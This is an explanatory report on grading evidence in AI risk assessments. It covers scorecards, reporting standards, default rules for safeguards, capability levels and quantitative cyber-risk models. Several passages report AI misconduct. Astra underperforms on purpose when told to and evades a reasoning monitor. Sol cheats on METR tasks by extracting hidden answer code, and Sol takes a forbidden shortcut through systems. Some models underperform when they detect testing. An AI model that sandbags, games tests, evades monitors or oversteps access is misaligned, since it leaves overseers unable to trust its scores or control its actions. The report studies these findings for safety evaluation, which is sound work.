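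The choice of credits and weights has little effect on the final levels. Naik and colleagues varied these and some other settings at random 2,000 times. The stripes earned by score changed for a median of 9 of the 30 agents they had assessed, but the final level never changed for more than one agent, because the gates usually determined it. The gate thresholds matter far more. Changing the required rating for the safety protections from 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 final levels. Naik and colleagues also set these thresholds by judgement, and nobody has yet compared them with actual harm.

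In this first trial, the judges saw only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Eighteen agents received a definite level, which was one stripe for 17 of them. The judges couldn't determine a level for the other 12 because they hadn't seen the files they needed. Naik and colleagues report an undetermined level as a range, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the assessment for a missing protection.

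The selection of files also affected how repeatable the levels were. When a second panel judged the same files, 27 of 30 levels matched. In another comparison, the panel and most agents' files had both changed, and only 11 of 22 levels matched. Anyone comparing two scorecards should therefore check that the raters saw the same evidence. The judges all came from one family of language models, so even the good agreement is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy.

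AgentStripes gives credit only for what the evidence shows, which is cautious when the item is a protection. But if the item were a dangerous ability, such as "can break into computer systems", a developer could make the model look safer by not testing for it. A developer applying this method to dangerous abilities should grade the evidence for the claim that the model *lacks* the ability, so that poor testing leaves the claim unsupported.

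### What outsiders can check

An outsider can grade only the evidence that a developer discloses, and developers often disclose little. Evaluation Cards is a public website that collects reported test results for thousands of models and attaches four signals to them:

- reproducibility, or whether an independent party could verify the score;
- completeness, or whether anyone tested the relevant risks at all;
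- provenance, or who ran the test, together with the type of risk it concerns;
- comparability, or whether two models' scores come from similar enough tests to compare.

Only about 3% of the scores on the site have complete documentation of the test setup. For one leading model, independent testers produced 69% of the results and the developer produced 31%. In some categories, however, every result came from the developer, so the overall share can hide a complete lack of outside evidence about a particular danger. The site does not combine the signals into a grade or ranking, and it leaves a result blank if nobody has reported it.

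*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. It has 28 criteria in six groups: how the test relates to a threat, how its makers built and scored it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, how the model did, how people did on the same test, and what the developer concluded. A reader gives a report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest.

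One criterion covers what a score would prove. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a sample answer in which a developer records before testing that a score below 60% on questions about laboratory problems would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further tests. Without this explanation, a reader would not know whether a score of 55% was a cause for concern.

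Some details could help an attacker. A developer can keep these private without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. The invented developer could earn excellent marks by describing its half-hearted testing in full. That description would still be useful, because readers could see how weak the testing was. It is too early to know whether the standard changes what developers disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from spring 2025, but those reports predate the standard.

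### Acting only above a threshold

GRADE and STREAM both leave the decision to people. Srivastava and Sah propose a rule for making it, as part of what they call "evaluability", meaning a system's ability to produce enough evidence for confident decisions. They write it as

take action *D* if and only if Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*).

Here Conf(*D* | *E*) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* warrants the action, and τ(*D*) is the threshold that the organisation fixed beforehand.

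Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic model with the same accuracy, and both set a confidence threshold of 0.9 for continuing to use it. Hospital A randomly chose which doctors got the model, so it can compare their patients with the patients of doctors who did not get it. Its confidence might be 0.95, so it continues. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure and cannot tell whether its patients would have done just as well without the model. Its confidence might be 0.6, so continuing is not warranted. It could collect better evidence, postpone the decision, add other protections, or continue and admit that the evidence does not support doing so.

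The numbers 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6 are invented here, because Srivastava and Sah prescribe no thresholds and do not calculate a confidence for either hospital. They name six properties that good evidence should have, such as being up to date and verifiable by outsiders. They deliberately leave open how these properties combine, and require only that an improvement in one never makes a system less evaluable. Organisations choose their own thresholds and methods for measuring confidence. Srivastava and Sah point to established methods for measuring confidence, such as Bayesian statistics, checks against known outcomes and structured questioning of experts, but do not say which to use.

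Whatever measure an organisation chooses has to meet several conditions, including calibration where someone can verify it. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Srivastava and Sah compare confidence in their sense to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a judgement that the evidence meets a standard, and say it is not a probability about the world. It is harder to see what an organisation would count to check such a judgement, because no later event shows whether the evidence for a decision was sufficient. Calibration may therefore not often be verifiable.

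Still, the rule is useful even if the measure of confidence is rough. An organisation that has to set its standard of evidence before it sees the results can't easily lower that standard because a launch date is close.

### What lowers the grade of an AI test

GRADE's reasons for rating down evidence apply fairly well to AI, but AI tests also have faults of their own. The direction of the error matters too, because a fault that makes a model look less capable than it is makes a negative result less trustworthy.

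The most obvious example is testing that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues describe one form of this, reported by Bowen and colleagues in 2025, in which developers publish results only for models that already have safeguards in place. Such a model may look harmless only because it refuses to answer, which is also the flaw in OpenAI's 2023 method.

A model may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. McCaslin and colleagues cite a closely related case, in which Singh and colleagues (2025) found that companies had tested several variants of a model and fitted them too closely to particular benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that the same could happen with safety tests. Familiar questions usually raise the score on a test of dangerous ability, so they cast more doubt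 on a bad result than on a reassuring one. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, they cast more doubt on a reassuring result, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests. Naik and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least 20 attack cases that the developer has not seen. Their scheme has a similar weakness, since they revised its rules after seeing how the 30 agents did, and they say it now needs to be tested on new agents.

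Some models can detect when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the score more precise, but it does not correct the error if a model is underperforming.

Without outside replication, nobody knows whether a result depends on choices that the developer made. For its 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, to open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. Someone who ran the published version on o3 would therefore not be repeating OpenAI's test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well.

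The last fault is distance from real use. For example, Naik and colleagues tested the part of their software that handles evidence from runs by running agents in scenarios they had written, with tools and protections they had supplied. In some runs, a fixed script replaced the language model. They concluded that they could learn nothing about the agents from the runs. Distance can bias a result in either direction, since multiple-choice questions may be easier than laboratory work, and a test without the tools that real attackers use may be harder than an attack.

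### Grading the invented case

The developer ran one test suite, which found no dangerous capability. The claim to grade is therefore that the model cannot help attackers break into computer systems. GRADE has no starting level for AI tests. Starting at High is generous, and the main argument for it is that the testers controlled the conditions, as researchers do in a trial.

| Possible fault | What the developer knows | Effect on the grade |
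|---|---|---|
| Weak effort to draw out the ability | The testers made little effort | One level down, to moderate |
| No outside replication | Nobody outside has repeated the test | One level down, to low |
| Questions seen in training | Unknown, but this would probably have raised the score | None |
| The model recognised the test | Unknown | None, but recorded as unknown |
| Distance from real use | Unknown | None, but recorded as unknown |

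The grade is low, so the truth may differ substantially from what the test found. A stricter assessor could call the lack of effort very serious, take off two levels for it and grade the evidence very low, but no assessor could reasonably grade it high.

The grade matters because it affects how much the test result should change the developer's mind. Suppose the developer believed before testing that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the test, and that a dangerous one passes 60% of the time because the testers do not try very hard. Out of 1,000 such models, all 900 harmless ones pass, and so do 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has a 60/960, or 6.25%, chance of being dangerous. This is above the break-even of 2.5%, so the developer should still restrict it. If better testers let only 10 of the 100 dangerous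 models through, the chance would be 10/910, or about 1.1%. This is below the break-even, so the developer could release the model without restriction.

The developer cannot tell from the word "low" whether the test misses 60% of dangerous models or 30%. At 30%, the probability that a model is dangerous after passing would be 30/930, or about 3.2%, which is still too high for an unrestricted release but much closer to the threshold. To measure the miss rate, someone would have to run the same test on models already known to be dangerous.

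## How do test results become a capability level?

To decide whether a score of 48% on a biology test justifies restricting a model, a developer has to assume who might cause harm, what help that person would need, and how good a model must be to provide it.

### From a threat to a level

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the safety report for three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, that the company released in July 2026. The section on biological weapons goes through every step:

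1. OpenAI describes a threat, in which someone with basic technical training makes a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model is High if it can give such a novice meaningful help.
3. It forms a hypothesis about what holds novices back. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the knowledge that people pick up only by doing the work.
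4. It chooses tests of that skill, four of them in this case.
5. For each test, it picks a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. For three of the four, this is roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts beat.
6. It compares the model's scores with the preset ones and judges the level.

OpenAI used the same four tests for Astra, the more capable model it released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each test because Astra refused to answer some questions.

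| Test | Preset score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A refusal can hide an ability, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate. Astra scores above the preset score on three of the four tests when refusals count as successes, but on only two when they count as failures.

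SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra on its own biology questions, excludes refused questions from its scores. The third test has 60 questions, so its two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio's method would give 38/44, or 86%. The preset score is 80%, so the same answers fall below it if refusals count as wrong (63%) and above it if refusals are excluded (86%) or count as correct (90%).

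The earlier steps are harder to check than the scores. If novices fail mainly because they can't obtain the materials, a model could do well on all four tests and still not help them much. The preset scores are also debatable, because a novice might get useful help from a model that is worse than most experts. OpenAI says it found such scores difficult to set for its newest biology tests, and it consulted 14 outside experts about them. Studies of people doing real laboratory work with a model's help would test the assumptions directly, and OpenAI says they could change its conclusion about the High level.

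### Why success and failure carry different weight

Breaking into a well-defended system during a test shows that a model can do so, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it too little time or poor tools.

In the previous section's calculation, a weak test that found nothing lowered the probability of danger only from 10% to 6.25%. A success on the same test would have raised it to 100%, because out of 1,000 models, 40 of the 100 dangerous ones would succeed and none of the 900 harmless ones would.

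Successes can be misleading too. Suppose 2% of the harmless models, or 18 of them, also succeed, but only because they have seen the answers or found a way to cheat. A model that succeeds then has a 40/58, or 69%, chance of being dangerous, which is still far above the 2.5% at which restriction becomes worthwhile.

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. OpenAI wanted to rule out that Sol had reached Critical, the highest capability level, in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave Sol a lot of computing power and let it work for days on widely used, well-defended software,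 including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete attack. OpenAI attributed this mostly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue.

OpenAI applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on hacking exercises. That is reasonable, but a smaller model is not always weaker. Terra had the highest score of the three on the multiple-choice test of hands-on biology, although this may be only because it refused more questions, and refusals counted as successes.

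A capable model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught the deception on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deception. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. The experiment shows only that Astra can hide its ability when told to, not that it would choose to. But it weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test and nobody caught it failing on purpose.

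### Two default rules

Tests often neither show that a model has a dangerous capability nor rule it out. The developer then needs a default, which can be either to add safeguards only once tests have shown the capability or to keep safeguards in place until tests have ruled it out.

One argument for waiting until tests show the capability before requiring safeguards is that safeguards burden many people who mean no harm, including cybersecurity defenders who look for flaws in order to fix them. Another is that nobody can prove a model lacks an ability, so a developer that required such proof might never remove its safeguards.

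The case for requiring safeguards until the capability is ruled out rests partly on the size of the harm and partly on incentives. If safeguards were required only once tests found the capability, a developer could avoid them by testing badly. Requiring them until the capability is ruled out means the developer has to test well before it can release its model without them.

The invented case shows when the choice of rule matters. The table gives the average loss per model, in millions of dollars, if a developer applies each rule to 1,000 models.

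| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous models that the test misses | Safeguards once shown | Safeguards until ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| 1% | 60% | 6.9 | 22.0 |

In the first row, a developer that waits for proof restricts 40 dangerous models, losing 220 on each, and releases the other 60, losing 1,000 on each. The total loss is 68,800, or 68.8 per model across all 1,000 models. Under the second rule, the developer restricts all 1,000 models because the weak test cannot rule out danger in any model. It loses 220 on each of the 100 dangerous models and 20 on each of the other 900, an average of 40 per model.

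In the second row, only 1.1% of the models that fail the test are dangerous, so a failure is enough to rule the capability out. Both rules then restrict the same models and have the same loss. In the last row, dangerous models are so rare that restricting every model causes more loss than it prevents. A developer that knew this could count the rarity as evidence, treat the capability as ruled out and release the model. But nobody knows the share of dangerous models in advance, least of all for a model more capable than any before it.

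So the second rule is the better default when tests are weak and danger is plausible. It must also state clearly what would rule the capability out, or the safeguards will stay in place however good the tests become.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic used the second rule when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. The policy required a higher level if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

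Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway, which it could do because it had prepared them in advance. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but Anthropic expected that later models might. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed anything stronger than ASL-3.

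To prevent misuse, separate programs called classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked only a small class of information about these weapons. The classifiers needed moderate extra computing power and could block some legitimate questions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To stop thieves from copying the model, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. A model is a very large file, so this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

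Anthropic called the decision proactive and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Its own rule, though, required the safeguards until it had established that the model was below the threshold. A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one the company treated as if it had. A scorecard can prevent this confusion by recording the finding (for Opus 4, "not ruled out") separately from the treatment ("ASL-3, provisionally").

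### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra but concluded that it could no longer rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August, from a few days of test results and the opinions of experts, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

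On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further delays. The company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Part of the reason was the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so Astra's test results do not explain all of the delay. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company took on these substantial burdens before it had confirmed the danger.

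Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

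OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

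Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but the company doesn't say how many. Nobody could reasonably claim that these results rule out the ability, though a sceptic could argue that OpenAI's experts showed it against only two systems and that Irregular's tests didn't confirm it. Under the second default rule, failing to rule out the ability would be enough to require the safeguards.

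On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. It had already restarted its largest training run four days earlier, once new security requirements were in place. For the release, it attached several safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version of the model that refuses more requests.
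- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.
- Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI expects that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the evidence for them has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to sabotage something. OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut through systems they were not supposed to touch. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of runs and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is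 reliable in other settings. A single failure, however, is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, so the evidence is asymmetric, as it is for dangerous abilities.

The GPT-5.6 system card shows that the same capability level can be assigned for different reasons. OpenAI treated all three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, the models had exceeded the preset score for High, with Sol scoring 96.7% on hacking exercises. In biology, OpenAI described the High level as a precaution, partly because two of the three tests with high scores may have become too easy to be informative.

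| Model and danger | Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Threshold not ruled out | ASL-3, provisionally |
| GPT-5.6 models, biology | High not ruled out | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 models, cybersecurity | High shown, Critical ruled out | High |
| Astra, cybersecurity, 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Stricter controls during development |
| Astra, cybersecurity, 1 September | Critical shown, in OpenAI's judgement | Critical |

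Further tests might remove the GPT-5.6 models' "High" rating in biology but would be unlikely to remove the one in cybersecurity. The rating alone doesn't show this difference.

### One model, three time horizons

Even a developer with a clear threshold can have trouble telling whether a model has reached it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

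Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each counting cheating attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
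| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (4/7) if the testers exclude the tasks where it cheated. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

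None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for software the model never wrote. Leaving it out assumes that the tasks the model cheated on were like the others, and in Sol's case it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the length of the longest task, so it depends on extrapolation.

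METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

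A scorecard for Sol should record all three figures with their intervals, the number of attempts that involved cheating, and METR's usual way of counting. It should also record that METR based its conclusion on other evidence. Otherwise a reader might assume that the conclusion came from the 11.3-hour figure.

The scorecard should then state whether the choice of method changes the level. Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 50 hours. The first figure, from METR's usual method, would put Sol well below it, but the other two would put it above, so the right entry would be "not ruled out". Choosing the method before testing would stop a developer from picking the most convenient figure afterwards, but it would not make the chosen method's figure more reliable. The disagreement between methods matters much less if they all put a model on the same side of the threshold.

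### A score of 2 out of 5

The invented developer scores capability on this ordinal scale:

| Score | Test results |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model fails even at the simple skills that the dangerous ability requires |
| 2 | The tests found no dangerous ability |
| 3 | The model reached some of the preset scores |
| 4 | The model reached most of the preset scores |
| 5 | The model carried out the dangerous task itself |

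The one test suite run so far showed no dangerous ability, so the capability score is 2. A score of 1 would require tests of the simpler skills, which the developer has not run.

The testers' score of 2 reflects what they saw, so they would have given the same score after a thorough test that found nothing. But based on the previous section's figures, the developer should restrict the model after the weak test and could release it without restriction after the thorough one.

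The developer should therefore never copy the 2 into a summary or launch document without its evidence grade. The complete entry is "capability 2 out of 5, evidence low, dangerous capability not ruled out". Better testing could raise the evidence grade without changing the 2, which would support an unrestricted release. It could also reveal an ability that the first testers missed and raise the score to 4.

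## How are likelihood, severity and uncertainty scored?

The invented developer's capability score is 2 out of 5, but its break-even of 2.5% is a probability, and no formula converts the score into a probability. Someone has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, whether in words ("unlikely"), as a band ("between 1% and 10%"), or as a number with a range ("4%, but possibly from 1% to 15%").

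Words, probability bands and numbers with ranges all have drawbacks. Two assessors can agree on a word while having very different probabilities in mind. A band has fixed limits, but a reader can't tell 2% from 9% if both fall inside it. A number with a range keeps the most information, but when the evidence is thin it can look more exact than it is, especially if someone copies the number without the range.

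### What readers make of "very unlikely"

The best-studied scale of probability words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Its 2007 report used words with these official meanings:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
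| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers take these words as the IPCC means them. For each of 13 sentences from the report, a few slightly altered, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw no definitions, a second could open the official table at any time, and two others saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence.

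Readers without numbers in the text interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions. Their median reading of "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the official minimum. They were much less accurate with "very unlikely", which had a median reading of 33%, the same as "unlikely".

The table of definitions barely helped. Budescu and colleagues checked how often a reader's whole range lay within the official one. Excluding one phrase that was not in the official table, this happened 6% of the time without the definitions and 13.5% of the time with them. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still well above the official maximum of 10%.

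Part of the trouble at the low end may come from negative wording in the sentences. One sentence described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". *Never Say “Not”* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made lay readers' judgements worse. The general pattern also appears outside Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and lay readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

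These readers were members of the public reading about the climate. A safety committee that uses the same few words every month might do better. But safeguard decisions depend on low probabilities, and the words are too coarse there even for someone who interprets them exactly as defined. "Very unlikely" covers both 1%, at which the hypothetical developer should release its model, and 8%, at which it should restrict it. Of the IPCC's phrases, only "exceptionally unlikely" would be enough to justify release.

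AI developers use similar words. Anthropic's system cards rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader can't tell from these words whether the risk went up by a tenth or tenfold, or whether Opus 5.5 was no more dangerous and Anthropic just knew less about it. The reader would need a numerical range for each rating, a description of the event being rated, and the reasons the rating changed.

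Budescu and colleagues recommend much the same for climate reports. They suggest printing a range next to every probability word and making it narrower when the evidence is better. In their experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower answers. They also recommend naming the source of the uncertainty, such as unreliable measurements or too little data, and defining the event precisely. "The model can help attackers" is a poor event to put a probability on, because two assessors may disagree about what counts as help. If the event is "The model can break into a fully updated browser within a week, without human help", they can disagree only about its probability.

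### Bands for likelihood and severity

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of events that could end in disaster, such as damage to a nuclear reactor's core, and estimates how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure and a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

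Assessors start with aspects of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace a chain of causes from each aspect to a harm in society, and also work backwards from harms to the aspects that could cause them. They break complicated scenarios into parts that are easier to judge, and use reference examples to keep their judgements comparable. They then give each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and the workbook combines the results into a report card.

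Wisakanto and colleagues suggest coarse bands, for instance one for each order of magnitude, because the events are new or rare and there are no accident statistics from which to calculate a precise probability. Such bands seem to reflect how little is known, and they are often precise enough for a decision. Suppose the harm from a model would be between 1,000 and 10,000 (in millions of dollars, as before), and its probability is between 0.01% and 0.1%. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 10. The invented restriction costs 20 and prevents 80% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds 25. The whole range is below that, so the developer can release the model without a more exact estimate.

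If the probability lies between 1% and 10%, the expected harm is between 10 and 1,000, and the bands are no longer precise enough to decide by. Assessors need finer estimates when the expected harm is near the break-even point. Bands can also introduce errors when people use them to rank risks.

Bands also suit severity because a word like "major" can cover harms of very different sizes, such as damage of a million dollars or a billion. Someone still has to choose the unit. Money makes different harms comparable, but the assessor must then put a price on injuries and deaths. Listing deaths separately avoids pricing them and leaves the decision-maker to weigh them against other harms.

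A single severity figure also does not show how the harm is distributed. The invented harm of 1,000 could be the average of a 90% chance of 500 and a 10% chance of 5,500 (450 + 550 = 1,000). The expected loss is the same as if the harm were always 1,000. The difference still matters to a company that could survive a claim of 1,000 but not one of 5,500, and to its insurer. A careful scorecard therefore gives both the average harm and the probability that the harm exceeds a stated amount.

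The record of uncertainty may be the most useful part of the procedure. Assessors write down the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate, so that when an assumption fails, a reviewer can find the estimates that depended on it. For the invented developer, the first assumption to write down would be that attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did.

Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk of failure by dividing it into components, looking up how often each kind of pump or valve fails, and combining the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like this, and an AI system may also fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore call for an ample buffer against unforeseen risks, much like the safety margin in the European Code of Practice. Assessors have to guess how large this buffer should be, however carefully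 they work out everything else.

### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) goes further and puts numbers on every step in the chain. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks. The paper argues that capability thresholds don't measure risk itself, so a developer who adds a safeguard can't know how much risk it has removed.

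One study modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The study first estimates each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, then estimates how AI of a given ability would change it.

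In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. Without AI, the most likely number of such groups is 10 (range 1 to 40), and each makes 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). To carry out the attack, the group has to succeed at all of the following steps. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, meaning that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

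| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Get the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
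| Extort the payment | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so one can multiply them. The most likely values give a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in a ransom payment. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, that is about 38 payments a year.

Doing the same with all the low values gives one payment in about 80 years, and using all the high values gives more than 4,000 payments a year. Neither is a sensible limit, because all twelve inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction at once. If two independent inputs each have a 5% chance of falling below their low value, the chance that both do is 0.25%.

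So Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution includes both ordinary and extreme years. The simulation also corrects a subtler error in multiplying the most likely values. The range for the number of groups extends much further above 10 than below it. Under the type of curve they fit, a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40 would give an average of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5 groups, not 10.

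Murray and colleagues show how they arrived at their estimate of 10 groups. They assume that 700 criminal affiliates carry out ransomware attacks and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups target companies like the one in the scenario, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Several of these figures are guesses or come from loosely related statistics. But a reader who thinks only 100 groups are the right size can change that number and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a "moderate" rating.

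### From a benchmark score to a risk

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks to measure what AI can do: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They order the tasks by difficulty and use the hardest task an AI system can solve as the input to the model. Experts then estimate each factor, assuming that attackers have full use of a system at that level.

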